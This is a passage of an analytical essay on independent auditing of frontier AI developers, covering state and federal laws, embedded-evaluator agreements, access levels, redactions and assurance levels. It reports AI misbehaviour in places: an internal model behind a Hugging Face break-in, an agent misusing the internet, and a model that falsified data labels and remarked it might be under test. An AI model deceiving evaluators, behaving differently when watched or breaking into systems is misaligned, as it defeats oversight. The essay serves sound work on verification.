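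The trade has a drawback even when a company accepts it, because a certified developer would no longer fear lawsuits over misuse. In Shavell's model, that fear pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. Ball suggests weaker protections that would keep some of this incentive. The protection could stop at, say, $500 million in property damage, or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. He accepts that fewer companies might join on those terms.

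### Would competition reward leniency?

A company that can choose its checker may choose the most lenient one. This gives checkers a reason to be lenient, because strict ones may lose clients.

To address this, Ball proposes that all of a checker's clients lose their protection when it fails. Suppose companies A and B both pick a checker they know to be lax, and one of B's models causes a major harm. The commission can then revoke the checker's licence, and both companies would lose their protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a checker that attracts careless clients.

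How well this works depends on how likely companies think revocation is. In an invented example, a lenient checker saves a company $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $50 million. The lenient checker is the better choice unless the company expects at least a 10% chance of revocation each year. Revocation would probably be much rarer than that. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct. The commission would also hesitate to revoke the licence of a checker that served most of the industry, because nearly every developer would lose its protection at once.

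With competition among checkers, several can try different methods at once, and a small developer can look for one that understands its product. But if companies choose their own checkers, the checkers compete to please them. If a public body assigned the checkers instead, they could compete on how many faults they found.

### Private bodies and public choices

A checker can measure how often a safeguard works, but somebody has to decide how often is enough. A filter that blocks nearly all requests for help with bioweapons may also block legitimate questions from biologists. Expertise alone can't settle how many of those questions it's acceptable to block, because the answer depends on whose interests matter more.

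In Hadfield's scheme, the government makes such decisions because it sets the outcomes. In Ball's, the private bodies write the standards, and the commission that licenses them has no broad power to make rules. Ball wants his scheme to cover only physical injury and loss of property, which almost everyone agrees are bad. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the bioweapons filter is about physical injury too. HB 628, a bill introduced in Ohio, would go further by letting each IVO choose which risks to assess.

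Kalkar and colleagues think that lawmakers should decide which systems need an outside check, and that IVOs should not decide for themselves which risks call for government action. This seems right, at least for the larger questions. A legislature can't set a threshold for every test, so private experts will have to fill in a lot of detail. But if those experts also decide how much danger the public should accept, voters can't replace them when they get it wrong.

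### What the law requires

Several American states have passed laws on outside checks, but only Illinois requires companies to have them. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Law or code | Status | Who must be checked | By whom | From when | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A competent outside auditor, with no licence needed | January 1, 2028, then every year | Published report; penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
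| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Courts can take an audit into account |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody, but AI auditors must register | Registered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Companies that volunteer | Up to five approved organisations | Probably July 1, 2027 | Supporting evidence for verified companies in civil cases |
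| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody | No checker yet; a state commission is studying IVOs | Possible licensing bill in early 2027 | None |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Companies that sign it and have the most powerful models | Outside evaluators that the company appoints | EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | Fines or restrictions under the AI Act |

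The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every year it must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act's definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer millions of dollars of consulting would have one.

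The auditor checks whether the company has kept to its framework but is not required to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. This is a serious limitation, given how badly most frameworks did when Stelling and colleagues graded them. But the Act requires frameworks to cover certain topics, including risks from models that the company uses only internally and from models that get around its oversight. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. Those requirements would cover a gap like the one in OpenAI's monitoring in July.

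Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The actual harm from the false tip in Philadelphia and from the break-ins at Hugging Face fell far below that. Kalkar and colleagues object that most American laws and bills on outside checks focus on frontier developers and catastrophes and neglect more common harms. They point out that the same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check. An Illinois audit would not cover bias in either use.

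California's two laws instead regulate the checkers. An early version of SB 813 resembled Ball's proposal. The state Attorney General would have licensed private bodies, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified product had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The legislature dropped this presumption and later a plan for a state commission on AI safety. The version that became law on September 9 requires the Government Operations Agency to work out who may call themselves an IVO and how to remove the designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

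AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From 2029, anyone selling or carrying out AI audits in California that check the controls a company needs to comply with state law must be registered, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Together, the two laws could produce a recognised profession of AI auditors, but those auditors would have to look to other states for audits required by law. Illinois will require such audits from January 1, 2028, the same day that California's criteria are due.

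Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a pilot, and a research institute will then evaluate the results, according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). An earlier bill, SB 5, contained almost the same pilot, which the General Assembly said would test whether outside verification can ensure that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. The audit company BABL AI gave a start date of July 1, 2027 for the SB 5 version, but the later bill, HB 5222, may have changed it. The pilot should be useful because it covers everyday AI systems as well as frontier models. Its main weakness is that participation is voluntary, and companies that expect to do badly are unlikely to volunteer.

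The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a suitable evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to find one. The second exception made sense when few evaluators existed, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

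### Proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires outside checks on frontier developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have CAISI license IVOs, which would audit frontier models twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection would make it easier to recruit checkers but remove one reason for them to be careful.

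The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. Trahan has since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the new version with the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

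The bills differ in how much they would require of companies. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

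Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model, and be capable of killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that, after criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

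The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly on who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act bars a developer from releasing a model until the regulator is satisfied, while Anthropic's draft allows the release unless the government can prove that the model is dangerous. The two rules lead to the same outcome when the evidence is clear, but not in cases like GPT-5.5, where AISI had found a serious weakness and could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it. A regulator with the power to approve releases could have told OpenAI to wait for another test. A government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe would probably have lost in court, because being unable to confirm that a safeguard works does not prove that it has failed.

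A reasonable argument for Anthropic's approach is that blocking a model is a drastic step, and a court hearing makes it harder for officials to do so for political reasons or out of excessive caution. But the word "imminent" makes the test very hard to meet, because evaluators usually find that a model could help someone do great harm, not that anyone is about to do it. A better rule might keep the court and lower the threshold, for instance by letting the government delay a release for a few weeks when an evaluator has found a serious fault and has not been able to check the repair.

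### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It set no dates at first, but the companies and the administration's AI task force have since agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

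A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The published list of commitments also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor, what they should examine, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. The order of the deadlines is awkward too, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for the internal standards they might check the company against, which each company can write for itself.

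The accord could still be useful because it covers leading developers a year before the Illinois audits begin, and auditors who start in January will learn things that lawmakers can use in later laws. But if a company dismisses its auditor, the accord lets the government do little more than complain.

### What can happen after a bad result

The simplest consequence of an adverse finding is publication. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer can first remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, as long as it describes the kind of information removed and explains why. State officials also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. This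 gap is strange because it leaves the officials who enforce the Act relying on a copy the company has edited.

A corrective order goes further and requires the company to fix the fault. An Illinois auditor can only recommend changes, but the Illinois Act requires developers to follow their frameworks, so a report of serious lapses could help the state seek a penalty. The maximum penalty is $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where the audit rule starts to apply, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

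The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. None of the state laws in the table lets an auditor or IVO block a release. The three bills in Congress would give the federal government that power, and Anthropic's draft would give the government a much weaker version of it. Blocking a release is the strongest response to a dangerous product, but also the most harmful one when the checker is wrong. It also does nothing about models that a company uses only internally, like the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in.

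A company that has legal protection can also lose it. Ball's proposal relies on this threat, as did California's until the legislature removed the presumption of reasonable care. Connecticut has a weaker version, in which a company that passes verification can use the result to support its case in a civil suit.

Finally, customers could choose to buy only from developers that have passed an audit. No law in the table requires this, but a bank or a government department could make it a condition of its own contracts. A developer that failed would then lose sales at once, without anyone having to go to court. It is uncertain whether buyers will do this, and DLA Piper says it remains to be seen whether the Illinois reports will affect firms that build on the audited models. Buyers would also need an audit that covers the risks they care about. A hospital worried about wrong doses, for example,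 would learn almost nothing about them from an Illinois audit of catastrophic risks.

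## Getting access to what the company knows

Before anyone can fine a company or block a release, a checker has to find the fault, and most of the evidence is inside the company. How much inside access the checker needs depends on the claim being checked. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions, but a checker has to read the company's records or talk to its staff to learn whether its monitors cover all its internal tests.

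### Five levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public product. Testers can use it to disprove many claims about how the product behaves, because one clear counterexample is enough, but it is much weaker for proving them. Chatbots often combine a model with separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so a tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

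The next level is access to the raw model, without the product's filters. This matters because a filter can fail or be off, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were on its contractor platforms. If the raw model would give dangerous advice, the company's safety claim depends entirely on the filter. But a test of the raw model misses the software around it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that an AI agent with a weaker model can outperform one with a stronger model if its surrounding software is better, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A tester who wants to know what an agent can do therefore needs the complete agent as well as the model.

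The third level is the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the versions saved during training, and the raw reasoning it writes before it answers. Access to these helps outsiders deal with models that sometimes notice they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples Astra also remarked that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended). An outsider who couldn't read the reasoning would probably have missed these remarks and trusted the low rate. Even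 with the reasoning, Apollo couldn't tell how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

The fourth level is access to internal documents and staff, the main evidence for claims about the company's conduct. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. This kind of access lets an evaluator use a company's own evidence to disagree with it. For example, METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and thought the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The weakness is that the company usually chooses which documents to hand over.

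At the highest level of access, the evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. She can follow up a surprising answer the next day and see what staff do when no review is due. This is useful for checking claims about conduct over time, such as "we investigate every severe alert". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this level of access. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, which it says a test before release would have missed. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the facts of the break-in support its argument.

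Even evaluators who work inside a company can't settle some questions. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra (2026) also points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, than check companies' statements one by one.

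Other evidence is held outside the developer. A hospital knows more than the developer about how its doctors use a model, and often nobody collects this information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside software firm for data about its own algorithm, and failed to supply that data completely or on time when the state's auditor asked for it. They want the law to make developers share information with evaluators checking a system that someone else has deployed.

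### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October and compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but on narrower terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

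*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out Apollo's own terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions from Apollo and OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and duration | Six staff, with company equipment and workspace | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
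| Access | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can remove, or ask to remove | Sensitive information in predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
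| Other publication terms | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can't publish what it learns only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

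METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is not much of a counterweight to OpenAI.

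OpenAI's most worrying term is the rule about internal models. If Transluce found a danger in a model like the one mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could not publish the result. It would still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than telling only the managers who ran the tests.

OpenAI also restricts conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that the monitors were off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report that. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't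 be enough* (2026). A worried employee might say nothing as a result. Under this rule, the team that noticed an agent misusing the internet in May could not have taken its concern privately to an evaluator.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. OpenAI also let these groups in voluntarily. But Apollo now says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot and that this could stop Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4.

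### Redactions and delays

Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings is weaker than it sounds, because a company can allow a conclusion to be published but remove the evidence for it. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". That is much broader than the predefined categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have had separate terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important evidence left out.

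The right to comment on redactions therefore matters a lot, because without it readers might assume that METR had published its best evidence and not realize that they are partly taking METR's word. Even with that right, readers can't check METR's reasoning, and Cotra argues that other scientists also need published evidence to tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private: it could help malicious actors, and it is commercially sensitive. Withholding information for the first reason protects the public, while doing so for the second mainly protects the company, although a training secret that helped a rival might also speed up a dangerous race. It would help if companies noted which reason applied to each redaction. An evaluator who has seen the original can also judge whether the company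 removed too much. METR (2026) did this in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions against four criteria.

Delays raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication and lets OpenAI request a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to carry out an attack, but less sense when the finding is that a manager skipped a test.

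### Access by right

All of these arrangements depend on an invitation, and an evaluator who needs another one next year has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It let companies drop out of the exercise without any public announcement and contested relatively few redactions. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices looks outrageous, but a tax inspector doesn't have to make them because a tax inspector doesn't need an invitation.

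The European Union already has a procedure for access by right in another field. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers study the risks that very large online platforms and search engines create. In outline, it works like this:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator and shows that the request is "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research.
2. If the regulator approves the researcher and the request, it tells the platform to provide the data.
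3. The platform can ask for changes, for example because the data would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to meet the researcher's need.
4. The regulator decides whether to accept the alternative.

The platform can object, but it doesn't make the final decision. The Act also allows for data vaults, controlled environments where researchers can study sensitive data without taking it away.

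Article 40 is only a template for AI, because the EU wrote it for online platforms and not for a developer's training records or unreleased models. A procedure with applications and objections would also suit a study of a chatbot released last year better than a test a week before launch.

Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea to independent verification organisations. Before testing begins, the checker would write down the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The body that licenses checkers would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a final and binding decision.

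Some evidence would still be missing, because it doesn't exist or the company refuses to provide it. Kalkar and colleagues would then allow a finding of "insufficient evidence" alongside pass and fail. This would give companies less to gain by hiding evidence. When a checker can report only on what it has seen, a company whose logs contain a serious failure may turn a fail into a pass by withholding them. Withholding them looks suspicious if the checker can report that it asked for the logs and didn't get them, since a company with clean logs would have good reason to show them.

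For this to work, a finding of "insufficient evidence" has to have consequences for the company. If regulators and customers treat it as harmless, a company that expects to fail will choose it every time. The checker also has to explain why the evidence fell short. Apollo reached a finding of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, partly because it had only three days, which more access could have fixed, and partly because the model was aware of being tested, which more time alone might not have fixed. Only a gap that more access could fix should count against a company.

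Kalkar and colleagues also propose to publish results in tiers:

- The company and the licensing body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something.
- Arbitrators would see the parts that bear on their dispute.
- A business using the model would learn how it performed in that business's own setting, without the developer's secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results pooled from many evaluations.
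- The public would get a statement of what the checker examined, the overall result and its limitations.

This would close a gap in the Illinois law, under which state officials receive only a redacted report. But the public tier gives little detail, which conflicts with what Cotra wants. A short verdict is enough when experts agree on the test, as they do for a petrol pump. When the verdict depends on an evaluator's judgement of whether a model might resist control, outside scientists need much more of the evidence to assess that judgement.

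Evaluators now get access by company invitation, but governments may yet make it a legal right. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal will be more useful if it covers what happens when a company refuses access.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers who test AI systems have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, and testing it may break its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which fully protected outside research. For example, researchers who jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security broke the rules and risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies also suspended some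 researchers who reported flaws. The review predates the embedding agreements, and individual policies may have changed since.

These rules have a purpose, since a company that sees someone trying to extract instructions for a nerve agent can't easily tell a researcher from a poisoner, and banning both is the cautious choice. But the rules may deter honest researchers more than poisoners, because a poisoner can open another account under a false name, while a university researcher who wants to publish can't hide so easily.

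A Stanford HAI brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers for testing a system in good faith. To be useful, the promise has to cover both account bans and lawsuits, because researchers without an account can't test anything and those who fear a lawsuit may not publish. Security researchers who test ordinary software are already protected by company promises, established customs for reporting flaws, and guidance from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection. Many signers would presumably benefit from it. So would the researchers who wrote the brief, since they do this kind of testing themselves.

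Defining good faith is the difficult part. A workable rule might require researchers to avoid other people's data and to warn the developer before publishing a dangerous flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how an evaluator can give such warnings and still be free to publish. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, such as a universal jailbreak, if attackers could soon exploit them and a technical fix is feasible. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, so a developer can't demand silence about every embarrassing answer by calling it a security vulnerability.

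A safe harbour would place little burden on developers and would let many more people look for faults, including those outside an invited evaluator's agreed scope. The company would also have no contract letting it edit the results. But a safe harbour only removes a punishment and doesn't give researchers the raw model, the logs or an interview with an engineer, so it can't replace the higher levels of access.

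### Security and trade secrets

Model weights would be valuable to a rival or a hostile government, so a leak from an outside evaluator could do a lot of damage. An evaluator that works with several developers, as METR does, holds secrets belonging to all of them.

Two security incidents that METR (2026) reported at its own organization this year illustrate the risk. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security.

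The simplest remedy is to keep the material where it is. Evaluators can work in the company's offices and on its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so they have less need to hold copies elsewhere. This makes them somewhat less independent, because a company that runs the computers may be able to see what they are searching for. Developers can also screen the evaluators, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. That makes leaks less likely but gives the company a say in who inspects it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body do the screening instead, and that checkers who mishandle secrets lose their licences.

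Evaluators can restrict information among themselves too. The policy that METR (2026) described in February has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage one careless person can do, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work for mistakes.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions in a safety test can train its model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores ways to protect both sides with cryptography and special hardware. In one simple version, the developer loads its model into a sealed computing environment, the evaluator loads the test, and only the score comes out, so neither side sees the other's material. This works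 well for a fixed list of questions but poorly for an investigation in which each answer suggests the next question, and it can't protect what is said in an interview.

Good security is expensive, especially for small evaluators. Requiring bank-grade security of everyone would leave the work to a few large firms. It would be better to match the protection to the sensitivity of the material. Someone who handles the weights of an unreleased model needs very strict controls, and far more of them than someone who reads a test plan to see whether a model may fill in forms on strangers' websites.

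## Verifying a safety claim, step by step

A checker with good access still has to reach a finding that other people can rely on, and she usually starts from a statement too loose to test. Suppose the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines says it is "safe for patients". A careful check would go like this:

1. The checker restates the claim so that evidence could disprove it. "Safe for patients" might become "when an adult asks about a common medicine, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than one answer in 10,000".
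2. She fixes the version of the system and the conditions of use. She records the model, its filters, its standing instructions and its tools, and decides whose questions to imitate, since a tired parent types differently from a pharmacist.
3. Before seeing any results, she writes down how many questions she will ask, how doctors will grade the answers, and what result would count against the claim.
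4. She gathers evidence from the test and from other places, such as complaints, logs and interviews with staff.
5. She looks for other explanations. A clean result could mean that the chatbot is careful, but also that the questions were easy, that the model had seen them in training, or that it recognised the test.
6. She reports what she could not test, such as questions in Bengali or records the company refused to show her.
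7. She lets the company answer. It can correct her facts but can't choose her conclusion.
8. She tests again when the company repairs a fault or changes the system, because the old result may no longer hold.

How much testing a claim needs depends on its wording. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, and the questions are independent, the chance that all n answers are good is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls below 5% only when n reaches about 30,000. A checker who asks 1,000 questions and gets 1,000 good answers can rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate in the claim. Even 30,000 good answers are evidence only about questions like hers, and someone trying to get a dangerous answer will look for questions she didn't think of.

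The written plan also guards against misleading results from trying many analyses. An analyst who tries 20 independent ways of analysing harmless data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one alarm. Someone hoping for good news can also keep trying methods until one makes a bad result disappear. A written plan makes it easier to see that a planned test was never run. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when something unexpected turns up, so the checker should be free to depart from her plan as long as she records the change.

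Letting the company respond is risky because it may use a chance to correct facts to negotiate the verdict. METR handled this well when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of other evidence, and it found the evidence in the report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. METR wrote an updated review to match the revisions it expected Anthropic to make, but it also published the original review and recommended that readers use the original, so anyone can compare the two. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see.

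### Four levels of assurance

Two checkers can both follow this procedure and deserve very different amounts of trust, because one may have taken the company's word for much more than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), meant to let readers see which kind of audit they are looking at. Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and more than twenty other organisations wrote the paper, though not every author endorses every claim in it.

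| Level | What the auditor does | What a good result justifies believing | Where the paper places it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system had certain properties at the time, if the company's information was right | The peak of current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Claims about the company as well as one system, with fewer assumptions about its honesty | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
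| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Stronger claims about the whole company, but not that it hid nothing important | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods that withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

The differences matter most when a company is dishonest. Suppose a developer gives the auditor a safer version of its model and sells customers a cheaper, riskier one. An AAL-1 auditor could miss the switch because she relies on the company to tell her which model customers use. An AAL-2 auditor might notice it in the release records or hear about it from an engineer. To rule it out, she would need a way to prove every day that customers are using the model she tested.

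A level describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit can still end in a terrible finding. But without such a scale, a company could have an outsider test one model for a week and then advertise itself as audited, and most customers wouldn't know how little that meant.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This speedup matters for safety because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than the company improves its safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speedup, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much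 to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

To have a question it could answer with data, METR asked how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade.

METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It worked from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It studied test scores, computing power used in training, headcount, and how much staff used AI. Some of the scores were for models Anthropic had not released. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on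 Anthropic's own records of their performance.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. The speed-up is the points gained per year since October 2025 divided by the points gained per year before then. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws a graph on which the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15.

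| Analysis | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same question under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimated speed-up also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. METR's judgement of "about 2" therefore rests partly on other evidence, some of which it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

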